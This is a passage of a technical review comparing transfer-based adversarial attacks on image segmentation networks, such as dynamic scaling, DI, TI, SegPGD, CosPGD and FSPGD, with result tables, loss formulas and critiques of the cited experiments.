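Gu and colleagues use a step size of 2.55 and a budget of 7.65 on the 0-to-255 scale, so a colour value that starts at 100 and rises in each of the first three steps reaches 107.65. A fourth rise would take it to 110.2, but clipping returns it to 107.65. If the next resizing factor is 1.3, the surrogate receives a copy of 666×666 pixels, while the image the attacker keeps stays at 512×512.

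Resizing adds little computation. On average, a resized copy has $1+\lambda^2/3$ times as many pixels as the original, or about 8% more at $\lambda=0.5$. The attack requires a lot of computation because it runs for many steps, 1,000 in the main experiments, but Gu and colleagues report that it already transfers well after 200.

Attacks on classifiers can transform the image without changing the label, because a photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog at any size. In segmentation, the label map records the class at each position, so it becomes wrong as soon as the contents of the image move.

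Wrong labels do more than add noise to the attack. Suppose the network gives a pixel a 98% probability of being road, which is correct. Write $z_c$ for its raw score for class $c$, $p_c$ for the corresponding probability and $y$ for the label. The derivative of the cross-entropy is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CE}}{\partial z_c}=p_c-\mathbf{1}[c=y],$$

where the last term is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. If the label is road, the derivative for the road score is −0.02, and the attack pushes that score down a little. If a misplaced label says sky, the derivative for road is +0.98, so the attack pushes the road score up. It then reinforces a correct prediction, and does so 49 times as strongly as it attacks the same pixel with the right label. At the start of an attack, when the network is right about most pixels and sure of them, a small share of misplaced labels could outweigh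 all the rest.

### Results against a fixed-size attack

Gu and colleagues compared dynamic scaling with their best fixed-size results, which used 1,000 attack steps on FCN-8s and five on each of the two ResNet surrogates. The table gives retained mIoU in percent, with the fixed-size attack listed before dynamic scaling. It leaves out FCN-16s, which is closely related to FCN-8s and gave similar results as a target.

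| Surrogate | Target | Pascal VOC | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN-8s, VGG16 | PSPNet, ResNet50 | 38 → 16 | 28 → 6 |
| FCN-8s, VGG16 | DeepLabv3, ResNet50 | 41 → 12 | 34 → 6 |
| FCN-8s, VGG16 | PSPNet, ResNet101 | 51 → 26 | 36 → 12 |
| FCN-8s, VGG16 | DeepLabv3, ResNet101 | 51 → 29 | 36 → 12 |
| PSPNet, ResNet50 | FCN-8s, VGG16 | 64 → 29 | 41 → 18 |
| PSPNet, ResNet50 | PSPNet, ResNet101 | 47 → 20 | 38 → 13 |
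| PSPNet, ResNet50 | DeepLabv3, ResNet101 | 48 → 23 | 41 → 14 |
| DeepLabv3, ResNet50 | FCN-8s, VGG16 | 38 → 28 | 37 → 18 |
| DeepLabv3, ResNet50 | PSPNet, ResNet101 | 28 → 16 | 34 → 13 |
| DeepLabv3, ResNet50 | DeepLabv3, ResNet101 | 28 → 17 | 35 → 11 |

Random resizing improved transfer in every row of the results on both datasets. On Pascal VOC, it lowered the plain mIoU of PSPNet with ResNet50 from 29.79% to 12.21% when the attack was made on FCN-8s. For attacks transferred from PSPNet with ResNet50 to PSPNet with ResNet101, resizing lowered mIoU from 37.06% to 16.10%. A white-box attack on PSPNet with ResNet50 leaves it at 5.09%, so random resizing closed about 70% of the gap between the FCN-8s attack and the white-box attack. In tests by Arnab and colleagues, three fixed sizes closed about a tenth of the gap, but those tests used other networks and only ten attack steps.

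Dynamic scaling helps less in short runs. In the ten-step tests by Song and colleagues, retained mIoU was 9 to 20 points lower with dynamic scaling than with PGD where their figures are reliable, and the momentum attack MI-FGSM lowered it further.

Dynamic scaling added almost nothing to the attack's strength against adversarially trained targets, which are networks that saw attacked images during training. A PSPNet trained this way kept 92% of its score under the fixed-size attack from FCN-8s and 91% under dynamic scaling. The largest gain against any such target was about three points. Adversarial training also lowers these networks' scores on clean images by several points.

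### Scale, or something else?

Under the scale explanation that Gu and colleagues favour, a perturbation must survive a change of size to transfer. They tested this by repeating an experiment by Arnab and colleagues, in which a network is tested on adversarial images made against it, shown at several sizes. The scores are mIoU in percent.

| Network and attack | 50% | 75% | 100% | Several sizes combined |
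|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN-8s, fixed size | 50.74 | 10.67 | 0.97 | 1.07 |
| FCN-8s, dynamic scaling | 10.40 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| PSPNet, fixed size | 64.00 | 56.11 | 2.17 | 6.52 |
| PSPNet, dynamic scaling | 21.85 | 2.91 | 2.07 | 2.72 |

Dynamic scaling makes the attack work almost as well at 75% as at full size. The attack is still clearly weaker at 50%, as expected, because 0.5 is at the edge of the range and the attacker almost never draws a scaling factor that close to it.

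That doesn't yet explain the better transfer to other networks. With the ResNet surrogates, dynamic scaling also prevents overfitting, even after 10,000 steps. The rows for PSPNet and DeepLabv3 therefore compare five steps at one size with 1,000 steps at many sizes. The gain could come from the variety of scales, the additional steps, or both.

The FCN-8s comparison is cleaner because attacks on that surrogate don't overfit even at a fixed size, and both versions ran for 1,000 steps. Random resizing still lowered the targets' retained mIoU by 22 to 28 points, about as much as for PSPNet and more than for DeepLabv3 on Pascal VOC. Resizing can therefore improve transfer substantially without reducing overfitting. This is the only part of the experiment that supports the scale explanation by itself.

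Even there, the support is indirect, because resizing changes more than the scale of objects. It also moves every object boundary relative to the pixel grid and recomputes every pixel from its neighbours. A perturbation that still works after resizing can't depend on the exact pixels it started from, and that alone might help it transfer.

The test of different values of $\lambda$ provides some evidence of this. With PSPNet on ResNet50 as the surrogate and FCN-8s as the target, $\lambda=0.1$ improved transfer by a large margin. Increasing it to 0.5 helped further, but beyond that the exact value hardly mattered. At $\lambda=0.1$, images are resized only to between 90% and 110% of their original size, which seems too narrow a range to bridge the difference between a VGG network and a dilated ResNet with pyramid pooling. This surrogate overfits, so the early gain may instead have come from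 reducing overfitting. The same test with FCN-8s as the surrogate would be more informative.

### Three methods from image classification

Attacks on classifiers have their own remedies for poor transfer, and He and colleagues adapted several of them to segmentation. DI, short for diverse inputs, resizes the image to a random size and fills the space around it with black, with a set probability at each step. TI, short for translation-invariant, is meant to imitate an attack on many slightly shifted copies of the image. It does this cheaply by blurring the gradient with a Gaussian kernel $W$ before taking the sign:

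$$x_{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\big(x_t+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(W*\nabla_{x_t}L(x_t,Y))\big).$$

NI adds Nesterov momentum, which Lin and colleagues proposed for attacks on classifiers. It doesn't transform the image in any way that the network would notice, but it belongs here because researchers usually test it beside the other two and combine it with them. It keeps a running total $g_t$ of past gradients. Before computing a new gradient, it looks ahead to where that total would carry the image:

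$$g_{t+1}=\mu g_t+\frac{\nabla L(x_t+\alpha\mu g_t,\,Y)}{\lVert\nabla L(x_t+\alpha\mu g_t,\,Y)\rVert_1},\qquad x_{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\big(x_t+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big).$$

The factor $\mu$ controls how quickly old gradients fade.

Park and colleagues tested the same three methods in 2025, but used 20 steps, while He and colleagues used ten. Both studies used a budget of 8. The next table shows some of Park and colleagues' results as retained mIoU in percent.

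| Study | Surrogate and target | Dataset | PGD | DI | NI | TI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | PSPNet ResNet50 to PSPNet ResNet101 | Pascal VOC | 70 | 41 | 43 | 82 |
| Park and colleagues | PSPNet ResNet50 to PSPNet ResNet101 | Cityscapes | 29 | 27 | 23 | 43 |
| Park and colleagues | PSPNet ResNet50 to FCN VGG16 | Pascal VOC | 76 | 62 | 55 | 62 |
| He and colleagues | DeepLabv3 ResNet50 to DeepLabv3+ ResNet101 | Pascal VOC | 54 | 38 | 34 | 50 |
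| He and colleagues | DeepLabv3 ResNet50 to DeepLabv3+ ResNet101 | Cityscapes | 39 | 25 | 18 | 34 |
| He and colleagues | FCN VGG16 to DeepLabv3 ResNet50 | Pascal VOC | 26 | 23 | 21 | 30 |

In mIoU, the first row runs from 54.73% for PGD to 32.00% for DI, 33.49% for NI and 64.50% for TI.

NI improves transfer in all six rows and is the best of the three in five of them. But momentum also makes the perturbation larger, as it did for MI-FGSM, and some of NI's advantage must come from that. With the DeepLabv3 surrogate on Pascal VOC, the image-quality scores of He and colleagues imply a typical change of about 5.8 per colour value for NI and 2.6 for PGD.

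DI's perturbations were the same size as PGD's, and DI still improved all 12 transfers that He and colleagues tested. I think these results are better evidence than NI's that an attack can transfer better than plain PGD with the same amount of distortion.

### Why blurring the gradient can hurt

TI's results differ from those of the other transformations. Park and colleagues found that it made transfer much worse between ResNet networks, while He and colleagues found that it usually helped slightly.

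Blurring removes detail from the gradient, and an attack on a segmentation network may need that detail. If the gradient along a row of pixels alternates between +1 and −1, a kernel with weights ¼, ½ and ¼ reduces every value to zero. Near the edge of a car, the blur also mixes the pixel changes that would mislabel the car with those that would mislabel the road. A classifier gives the whole picture one label, so an attack on it probably depends less on precision at such boundaries.

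The results on the surrogate partly support this. On Pascal VOC, blurring raised the PSPNet surrogate's score under attack from 7.72% to 18.28%, so it weakened the attack even where transfer plays no role. On Cityscapes, the surrogate scored about equally low with and without the blur (1.64% and 1.83%), but the attack still transferred worse with it. The blurred perturbation must therefore have worked in a way specific to the surrogate.

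TI's shortcut of blurring the gradient is also a poor substitute for a properly aligned attack on shifted images. When an image shifts by a few pixels, the output of a convolutional segmentation network roughly shifts with it. If the label map shifts too, the loss stays the same, and averaging over the shifted copies gives back the original gradient rather than a blurred one.

Kernel width probably explains much of the disagreement between the studies, though Park and colleagues don't state theirs. He and colleagues call the choice of kernel the bottleneck of TI because TI's results hardly changed with more steps. In both studies, blurring helped attacks from ResNet surrogates against the FCN with a VGG backbone. In the tests by Park and colleagues, it helped from all four surrogates, lowering the FCN's mIoU by nine or ten points. The FCN may respond more to coarse patterns because its predictions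 start from a coarser grid, but nobody seems to have checked.

### DI on Cityscapes

DI nearly halved the target's score on Pascal VOC compared with PGD, but on Cityscapes its advantage in the PSPNet pair shrank to about two points. Park and colleagues' other Cityscapes results were worse for DI, which beat PGD in two of their eight pairs of convolutional networks and lost in six. When adversarial examples made on PSPNet with ResNet101 were tested on PSPNet with ResNet50, the target's mIoU was 9.71% under PGD and 16.94% under DI.

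PGD already transferred well on Cityscapes in these tests, and the limited room for gain can explain a small improvement but not a loss. Other attacks in the same experiment also lowered the scores much further.

Misplaced labels are a more plausible cause. He and colleagues' formula for DI transforms the image but leaves the label map unchanged, as in classification. If DI shrinks a 512-pixel image to 460 pixels and centres it in the frame, the middle stays in place but the edges move inwards by 26 pixels. Most of a large road still overlaps its old labels, but a traffic-light pole ten pixels wide near the edge no longer does. Cityscapes contains many poles, signs and distant pedestrians, while a Pascal VOC photograph often shows one or two large objects on a background, so the same movement should do more harm on Cityscapes. Park and colleagues don't say whether their version of DI moves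 the labels.

This can't be a general property of the dataset, though, because DI worked well on Cityscapes for He and colleagues, lowering the retained score by 7 to 19 points in all six of their Cityscapes transfers. They write that DI transfers poorly on Cityscapes and has its lowest success rate there, but their own results contradict this. The difference between the two studies may be due to how far each version of DI resizes the image. A rerun with moved labels and a stated range of sizes would test this.

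### Combining the methods

He and colleagues combine the three methods into what they call an ensemble attack, which uses several techniques on a single surrogate rather than several surrogates. At each step, the attacker looks ahead along the accumulated gradient as in NI, resizes and pads the image as in DI, blurs the resulting gradient as in TI, and adds it to the running total. The next table compares the ensemble attack with NI alone, as a percentage of the clean score.

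| Surrogate | Target | Dataset | NI | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3, ResNet50 | DeepLabv3+, ResNet101 | Pascal VOC | 34 | 26 |
| DeepLabv3, ResNet50 | FCN, VGG16 | Pascal VOC | 65 | 48 |
| FCN, VGG16 | DeepLabv3, ResNet50 | Pascal VOC | 21 | 21 |
| FCN, VGG16 | DeepLabv3+, ResNet101 | Pascal VOC | 29 | 29 |
| DeepLabv3, ResNet50 | DeepLabv3+, MobileNetV2 | Cityscapes | 24 | 11 |
| DeepLabv3+, MobileNetV2 | DeepLabv3, ResNet50 | Cityscapes | 38 | 17 |
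| DeepLabv3+, ResNet101 | DeepLabv3, ResNet50 | Cityscapes | 14 | 15 |

The ensemble beat NI in nine of 12 transfers with perturbations of the same size, so the extra gain comes from resizing and blurring rather than a larger distortion. The gain was largest between different kinds of backbone, where plain attacks do worst.

The ensemble did not improve transfer from the FCN surrogate. That would make sense if DI and TI mainly prevent overfitting, since attacks on this kind of surrogate show no overfitting. But dynamic scaling improved transfer from a VGG-based FCN by more than 20 points. Unlike DI, dynamic scaling also resizes the label map, and it ran for 1,000 steps, while the ensemble ran for ten. Either difference could explain why dynamic scaling helps with an FCN surrogate and the ensemble doesn't.

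In a preliminary test, He and colleagues also attacked Segment Anything, a large transformer network that outlines whatever object the user points to. They computed perturbations on its smallest version, using 16 steps and a perturbation budget of 12, and tried them on the two larger versions. Both NI and the ensemble transferred, but NI transferred better. He and colleagues suspect that these combinations suit convolutional networks better. The evidence is a set of example pictures, so the test doesn't measure how often this happens.

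### Moving the labels with the image

*A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks* (Liang and Pun, 2026) directly tests how much leaving the labels in place hurts transfer. It runs four attacks from image classification on segmentation networks, each in two versions that differ only in how they treat the label map. One version keeps the label map fixed, and the other applies every movement of the image to the label map too.

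The four attacks move the image in different ways:

- DEM uses resized and padded copies at several scales.
- SIA mixes several kinds of transformation.
- BSR cuts the image into blocks, shuffles them and rotates them.
- I-C adds noise, shuffles blocks and resizes.

All four use momentum and average the gradient over several transformed copies at each step. Liang and Pun ran them for ten steps with a budget of 10 on the 500 Cityscapes validation images, scaled to 768×768 pixels. The surrogate is a DeepLabv3 with a ResNet50 backbone, and the targets are six other convolutional networks, one of which shares that backbone. Each cell gives the average retained mIoU in percent, first with fixed labels and then with moved ones.

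| Attack | On the surrogate itself | On the six targets |
|---|---|---|
| DEM | 2 → 1 | 9 → 7 |
| SIA | 10 → 3 | 17 → 7 |
| BSR | 56 → 6 | 59 → 12 |
| I-C | 38 → 9 | 43 → 18 |

With fixed labels, BSR barely works even as a white-box attack. The surrogate keeps more than half its score against a perturbation computed from its own gradients, as we would expect if misplaced labels make the attack reinforce correct predictions. Moving the labels with the image fixes most of this. It helps DEM only a little, because resizing and padding leave most large regions near their old positions, but it greatly helps the two attacks that shuffle blocks.

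Moving the labels helped in other settings too. On Kvasir-SEG, a set of medical images for outlining polyps, it lowered the average mIoU under attack from 49.91% to 31.80%. For object detectors, where the attacker has to move the boxes, the average detection score on the COCO dataset fell from 17.89 to 5.25. These averages include the surrogates.

Dynamic scaling already moved image and labels together in 2021, although Liang and Pun present their later work as the first to apply input-transformation attacks successfully to tasks like segmentation. They do show that moving the labels with the image also works for transformations far more drastic than resizing. They also cite the mixed results of He and colleagues as evidence of misplaced labels, but this is doubtful because the only transfers in those results that became worse than plain PGD used TI, which blurs the gradient and never moves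 the image.

The BSR result also counts against the scale explanation. BSR rotates and shuffles but doesn't resize, so it doesn't expose the surrogate to other scales. If transfer depended on a matching range of scales, BSR should have transferred poorly. With moved labels, it left the targets with only 12% of their scores, compared with 46% for SegPGD, a version of PGD that changes how the loss weights the pixels.

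Part of BSR's lead over SegPGD must come from momentum and from averaging over copies, since SegPGD uses neither. Liang and Pun don't report a momentum attack without transformations, which would separate the two. A decisive test would run shuffling with moved labels for 1,000 steps on an FCN-8s surrogate, where overfitting plays no role, and compare it with dynamic scaling at the same step size and budget. If shuffling did equally well, the scale at which networks recognise objects would explain little of dynamic scaling's success.

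## Does changing the attack's loss improve transfer?

Changing how much each pixel counts in the loss makes an attack stronger on the surrogate, but it barely improves transfer and sometimes makes it worse. Computing the loss on the network's internal features instead of its predicted labels seems to work much better. In Park and colleagues' tests on Pascal VOC, a feature-based attack made on a PSPNet with ResNet50 reduced the mIoU of a PSPNet with ResNet101 to 22.24%, while plain PGD reduced it to 54.73%. But they developed the feature-based attack themselves, and their experiments only partly support their explanation of why it transfers.

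### Pixels that are already wrong

The per-pixel loss counts every pixel equally, but by the derivative given earlier, its gradient weights each pixel by $1-p$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the pixel's true class. A pixel at 5%, which the network probably already mislabels, therefore gets almost ten times the weight of a pixel at 90%. Raising the loss further on the first pixel gains the attacker almost nothing on the surrogate, because its label is already wrong.

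Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, blame this imbalance for the large number of steps that PGD needs against segmentation networks. (They are the same four researchers who introduced dynamic scaling.) When they tracked the loss during attacks, the wrong pixels made up most of it. Their attack, SegPGD, sorts the pixels at every step into a set $R$ that the surrogate labels correctly and a set $W$ that it labels wrongly. At step $t$ of $T$, the loss is

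$$L=\frac{1-\lambda_t}{H\times W_0}\sum_{i\in R}\mathrm{CE}_i+\frac{\lambda_t}{H\times W_0}\sum_{i\in W}\mathrm{CE}_i,\qquad \lambda_t=\frac{t-1}{2T},$$

where $H$ and $W_0$ are the image's height and width. At the first step $\lambda_t$ is 0, so only the correct pixels count. At the last of 20 steps it is 0.475, and the two sets count almost equally.

The table below gives the true-class probabilities of four pixels in a two-class example. The other columns give each pixel's share of the total influence on a ten-step attack, assuming these probabilities stay constant.

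| Pixel | True-class probability | Label | Plain average | SegPGD, step 1 | SegPGD, step 6 | SegPGD, step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | correct | 4% | 20% | 9% | 5% |
| B | 0.60 | correct | 18% | 80% | 37% | 21% |
| C | 0.20 | wrong | 36% | 0% | 25% | 34% |
| D | 0.05 | wrong | 42% | 0% | 29% | 40% |

When the loss is a plain average over pixels, the two misclassified pixels contribute 78% of the gradient. With SegPGD, their share is zero at the first step and 74% at the last. Only the shares matter, because PGD uses the sign of the gradient and discards its size.

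An attacker could also ignore misclassified pixels throughout the attack, which is roughly what DAG does. Gu and colleagues found that this works less well because some of the ignored pixels return to their correct labels. Fixed values of $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.3 also did worse than a rising $\lambda$, and three rising schedules worked about equally well.

### Finer weights

Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2024), in *CosPGD*, replace SegPGD's two groups with a continuous scale. They want the attack to act on the whole image, and they weight each pixel's loss by how well the surrogate's output agrees with the label. The measure of agreement is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Write $p_i$ for the vector of class probabilities at pixel $i$, and represent the label as a vector with a 1 for the true class $y_i$ and 0 elsewhere.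 The weighted loss is then

$$L=\frac{1}{H\times W_0}\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{CE}_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{p_{i,y_i}}{\lVert p_i\rVert_2}.$$

The weight is close to 1 for a confident correct prediction and close to 0 for a confident wrong one. If the attacker treats the weights as constants when computing the gradient, the shares of the four pixels above become 15%, 49%, 29% and 7%. The share of pixel D, the most confidently wrong, falls from 42% to 7%.

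Maag and Fischer (2024) take this approach further in *Uncertainty-Weighted Loss Functions for Improved Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*. They give more weight to pixels whose labels are easy to change and drop from the loss any pixels that the network confidently misclassifies.

The attack of Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *RP-PGD*, also takes a pixel's history into account. It divides the image into three regions:

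- The true region holds the pixels that the surrogate has labelled correctly at every step so far.
- The boundary region holds those that it labelled correctly on the clean image but got wrong at some later step, even if they have since recovered.
- The false region holds those that it already got wrong on the clean image.

With $\mathcal{T}$, $\mathcal{B}$ and $\mathcal{F}$ for these regions, the region loss is

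$$L_R=\frac{1}{H\times W_0}\left(\frac{2T-t}{2T}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{T}}\mathrm{CE}_i+\frac{t-1}{2T}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{B}}\mathrm{CE}_i+\frac{1}{2T}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{F}}\mathrm{CE}_i\right).$$

The false region gets a small, fixed weight because its pixels rarely become correct during the attack. When Zhang and colleagues ran PGD on a PSPNet for 100 steps, fewer than 1% of the pixels that were wrong at the start became correct. If pixel D in the example was wrong from the start and pixel C went wrong during the attack, the shares at step 6 are 12%, 47%, 33% and 8%.

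RP-PGD adds a second loss that acts on the network's features. For each class, it averages the features of the true-region pixels that the surrogate assigns to that class. It then raises the cosine similarity between the averages of different classes to make the classes harder to tell apart. The full loss is $0.75L_R+0.25L_P$, where $L_P$ is this similarity.

Most of RP-PGD's strength on the surrogate comes from its use of regions. Zhang and colleagues ran 100-step attacks on a PSPNet on Pascal VOC. Attacking only the true region reduced mIoU to 2.65%, adding the boundary region reduced it to 0.65%, and using all three regions reduced it to 0.61%. Adding the feature loss to all three regions reduced mIoU to 0.48%, while the feature loss alone reduced it to 8.74%.

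### Stronger on the surrogate

Park and colleagues compared these attacks under the same conditions. The table gives mIoU in percent on Pascal VOC for attacks made on a PSPNet with ResNet50. FSPGD is their own attack on internal features.

| Attack | PSPNet, ResNet50 (surrogate) | PSPNet, ResNet101 | FCN, VGG16 | DeepLabv3, ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.22 | 78.39 | 59.80 | 82.88 |
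| PGD | 7.72 | 54.73 | 45.70 | 59.41 |
| SegPGD | 5.41 | 54.10 | 45.43 | 58.95 |
| CosPGD | 1.84 | 56.63 | 45.99 | 64.37 |
| RP-PGD | 0.38 | 63.80 | 46.85 | 69.96 |
| FSPGD | 3.39 | 22.24 | 19.75 | 16.84 |

All three reweighted attacks beat PGD on the surrogate. SegPGD also transfers better than PGD, but by less than one point. CosPGD and RP-PGD transfer worse. RP-PGD reduces the surrogate's score to nearly zero, yet it does the least damage to every target. The PSPNet with ResNet101 keeps 81% of its clean score under RP-PGD and 70% under PGD.

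With DeepLabv3 on ResNet50 as the surrogate, the results for the two ResNet101 targets were similar. Against the FCN, the reweighted attacks and PGD differed by less than half a point. The published results for the ResNet101 surrogates are harder to use because their column headings are probably wrong. The headings list ResNet101 targets, but Park and colleagues say that surrogate and target never share a backbone. If the headings were right, the same network would also score 10% as the surrogate and 55% as the target in one entry.

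The reweighted losses were designed for other purposes, so these results don't make them failures. Agnihotri and colleagues call CosPGD a white-box attack in their title, and both SegPGD and RP-PGD were meant to supply strong examples for adversarial training. For an attacker who needs transfer, an attack's score on the surrogate is a poor guide to how well it will work on other networks.

Zhang and colleagues claim that RP-PGD transfers better than other attacks. As part of their evidence, they attacked an adversarially trained PSPNet for 100 steps and tested the resulting images on DeepLabv3 networks that had been adversarially trained in five different ways. The DeepLabv3 networks scored lower on RP-PGD's images than on SegPGD's in all ten comparisons, by 2.7 to 4.2 points on Pascal VOC and 2.0 to 7.6 on Cityscapes.

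Both sets of results may be right, because Zhang and colleagues used ResNet50 for both the surrogate and the targets, while Park and colleagues changed the backbone. Attacks usually transfer well between networks with the same backbone, so an attack that is stronger on the surrogate could easily be stronger on Zhang and colleagues' targets too. The two tests also differ in their use of adversarial training. Attacking normally trained networks with both the same and different backbones would show which difference matters.

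### Why more efficient attacks might transfer less

One possible reason is that PGD keeps increasing the loss on pixels the surrogate already mislabels, which doesn't add errors on the surrogate but does help against the target. Suppose the surrogate mislabels a road pixel as pavement by a narrow margin, while the target still labels it as road. Increasing the loss on that pixel further might change the target's label too. CosPGD gives the pixel less weight as the surrogate becomes more confident in the wrong label, and concentrates on pixels the surrogate still labels correctly, which aren't necessarily the ones the target labels correctly.

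SegPGD's results fit this account, since the attack returns most of the weight to the wrong pixels in later steps and transfers about as well as PGD. RP-PGD is harder to explain, because it transfers poorly even though its weights for the true and boundary regions are almost identical to SegPGD's weights for correct and wrong pixels. Its poor transfer must therefore have another cause, such as the tiny weight on the false region or the added feature loss. Running RP-PGD without the feature loss on a ResNet101 target would help to separate these. None of these studies measured how far the surrogate's wrong pixels were from the decision boundary, so the account remains a guess even for CosPGD.

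The results also provide little evidence about whether averaging the gradient over pixels causes overfitting, because every reweighted loss still averages over many pixels.

### Favouring the pixels that have moved

Jia and colleagues designed TranSegPGD to improve transfer. Its first stage gives more weight in the loss to correctly labelled pixels, as SegPGD does. Its second stage gives more weight to the pixels whose output the attack has already changed the most.

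The measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. With $p_i$ for the surrogate's class probabilities at pixel $i$ of the attacked image, and $q_i$ for those on the clean image, it is

$$D_i=\sum_c p_{i,c}\log\frac{p_{i,c}}{q_{i,c}}.$$

Pixels whose $D_i$ is above the image's average go into a set $P_H$, and the rest into $P_L$. The second-stage loss is

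$$L=\frac{1-\beta}{H\times W_0}\sum_{i\in P_H}\mathrm{CE}_i+\frac{\beta}{H\times W_0}\sum_{i\in P_L}\mathrm{CE}_i,$$

with $\beta$ small enough for $P_H$ to carry more weight.

Jia and colleagues take the idea from image classification, where earlier work found that adversarial examples transfer better when they are further from the distribution of clean images. They treat each pixel as a separate image. The result may not carry over to segmentation, because neighbouring pixels share most of their features and the KL divergence measures a change in the surrogate's output rather than in the image.

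The second stage does nearly the opposite of SegPGD. If all four pixels in the earlier example started with a true-class probability of 95%, their divergences would be about 0.02, 0.56, 1.91 and 2.65. Only C and D are above the average of 1.28, so the extra weight goes to them, the misclassified pixels that SegPGD gives less weight at first.

The paper is also unclear about when the second stage begins. The text suggests that it begins once every pixel is misclassified, but the published algorithm continues the first stage as long as any pixel is misclassified, so the second stage would almost never run. The condition is probably a misprint for "as long as any pixel is correctly classified". Even with that correction, the second stage would seldom run, because 20 steps rarely fool every pixel.

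Jia and colleagues enabled each stage separately in their own test on Pascal VOC. The scores are mIoU in percent for attacks generated on a PSPNet with a ResNet50 backbone.

| Stages used | Surrogate | PSPNet, ResNet101 | DeepLabv3, ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (PGD) | 4.60 | 36.91 | 38.59 |
| First only | 2.80 | 36.38 | 38.03 |
| Second only | 3.93 | 36.15 | 37.22 |
| Both | 1.55 | 34.57 | 36.74 |

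The second stage alone lowers the targets' scores by only 0.8 and 1.4 points, though Jia and colleagues write that it improves transfer "a lot". Both stages together lower the scores by about two points. Across all eight pairs with different backbones, TranSegPGD beat PGD by 1.3 to 3.3 points, and SegPGD beat PGD by 0.2 to 1.2.

The improvement is consistent but small compared with the effect of other changes to the attack. Adding momentum to PGD lowered the score of the PSPNet with ResNet101 from 36.91% to 29.71%, and then adding TranSegPGD's weights lowered it to 26.42%. The choice of trained network makes an even larger difference. Park and colleagues ran PGD between the same two architectures with the same budget, step size and number of steps, but their target scored 54.73% instead of 36.91%. That 18-point difference is much larger than any improvement from reweighting in either study.

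Song and colleagues independently tested three of these losses, comparing SegPGD, TranSegPGD and CosPGD with PGD on six pairs of networks per dataset, all with different backbones. The next table shows how much more each attack lowered the target's mIoU than PGD did, in percentage points. A negative number means that PGD lowered it more.

| Attack | Pascal VOC, average | Pascal VOC, range | Cityscapes, average | Cityscapes, range |
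|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegPGD | 0.9 | −1.2 to 3.4 | 2.4 | 0.7 to 4.4 |
| TranSegPGD | 1.6 | −0.4 to 5.1 | 3.6 | 1.9 to 5.5 |
| CosPGD | 2.6 | −3.0 to 7.1 | 3.4 | −0.1 to 7.1 |

These attacks have nearly the same image-quality scores as PGD, so their gains don't come from larger perturbations, though some of Advanced-FGSM's gains may.

The results roughly agree with the other studies for SegPGD and TranSegPGD, but not for CosPGD. Song and colleagues found that CosPGD slightly improved transfer on average, while Park and colleagues found that it mostly reduced transfer. Park and colleagues ran 20 steps and Song and colleagues ran ten, so CosPGD may have overfit during the extra steps. But the networks also differed, and a plot of the target's score after every step would be needed to tell whether the extra steps were responsible.

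### Attacking features instead of labels

Feature Similarity PGD (FSPGD) keeps PGD's steps and clipping but replaces the cross-entropy loss with two losses on the surrogate's intermediate features. The surrogate's feature map has a vector at each of its $N$ positions. The vector at position $i$ is $f_x(i)$ for the clean image and $f_a(i)$ for the attacked image.

The external loss compares each position with itself before and after the attack:

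$$L_{ex}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(f_x(i),f_a(i)\big).$$

Because of the minus sign, raising $L_{ex}$ turns the features away from their clean directions.

The internal loss compares different positions within the attacked image and is meant to make the features of separate objects of the same class less similar. Park and colleagues noticed that a network gives such objects very similar features. In their example, the features of one car closely match those of other cars in the scene, even after a PGD attack. They argue that the perturbation then repeats from car to car, which makes it less varied and less likely to work on another network.

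It first needs to find which positions are alike. A mask $M$ selects pairs from the clean features:

$$M(p,q)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p\neq q \text{ and } \cos\big(f_x(p),f_x(q)\big)>\tau,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $\tau$ is $\cos(\pi/3)$, or 0.5, so the mask keeps every pair of vectors less than 60 degrees apart. With $K$ for the number of selected entries, the internal loss is

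$$L_{in}=-\frac{1}{2K}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}M(p,q)\cos\big(f_a(p),f_a(q)\big).$$

On a 512×512 image with a feature map at 1/8 of its size, there are 4,096 positions and about 8.4 million pairs to compare.

The attack shifts gradually from the internal loss to the external one. At step $t$, counted from 0 to $T-1$, it raises

$$L=\frac{t}{T}L_{ex}+\Big(1-\frac{t}{T}\Big)L_{in}.$$

The first step uses only the internal loss, and the last of 20 steps gives the external loss 95% of the weight.

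To see how the external and internal losses differ, suppose the clean feature vectors of two cars point at 0 and 25 degrees, so their cosine similarity is 0.91. If the attack rotates both vectors 90 degrees in the same direction, each one's similarity to its clean version falls to 0, which is the aim of the external loss. But the vectors are still 25 degrees apart, so the internal loss is unchanged. If the attack instead moves them to −35 and 55 degrees, they are at right angles and the internal similarity falls to 0. However, each vector's similarity to its clean version is still above 0.8, so later layers may still recognise both as cars.

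Neither loss uses the label map, so FSPGD doesn't need the true labels, unlike the other attacks in these experiments. *A Generative Victim Model for Segmentation* (2026) goes further, describing an attack that needs no segmentation surrogate. The attack estimates the distribution of natural images and changes the pixels to make the image less likely under that distribution. The paper reports that the resulting examples transfer.

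Park and colleagues found that FSPGD transferred better than every other attack they tested on Pascal VOC. FSPGD examples crafted on PSPNet-ResNet50 reduced PSPNet-ResNet101 to 28% of its clean score, DeepLabv3-ResNet101 to 20% and the FCN to 33%. PGD reduced them to 70%, 72% and 76%. FSPGD also lowered scores much further than NI and DI, the best of the methods borrowed from classification. Scores were nearly the same when the FSPGD examples were crafted on DeepLabv3-ResNet50.

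The FCN result is especially interesting because FCN has a VGG backbone, and attacks made on ResNet surrogates usually transfer badly to it. FSPGD's perturbation must affect something that quite different backbones share.

### Are the features of one class too alike?

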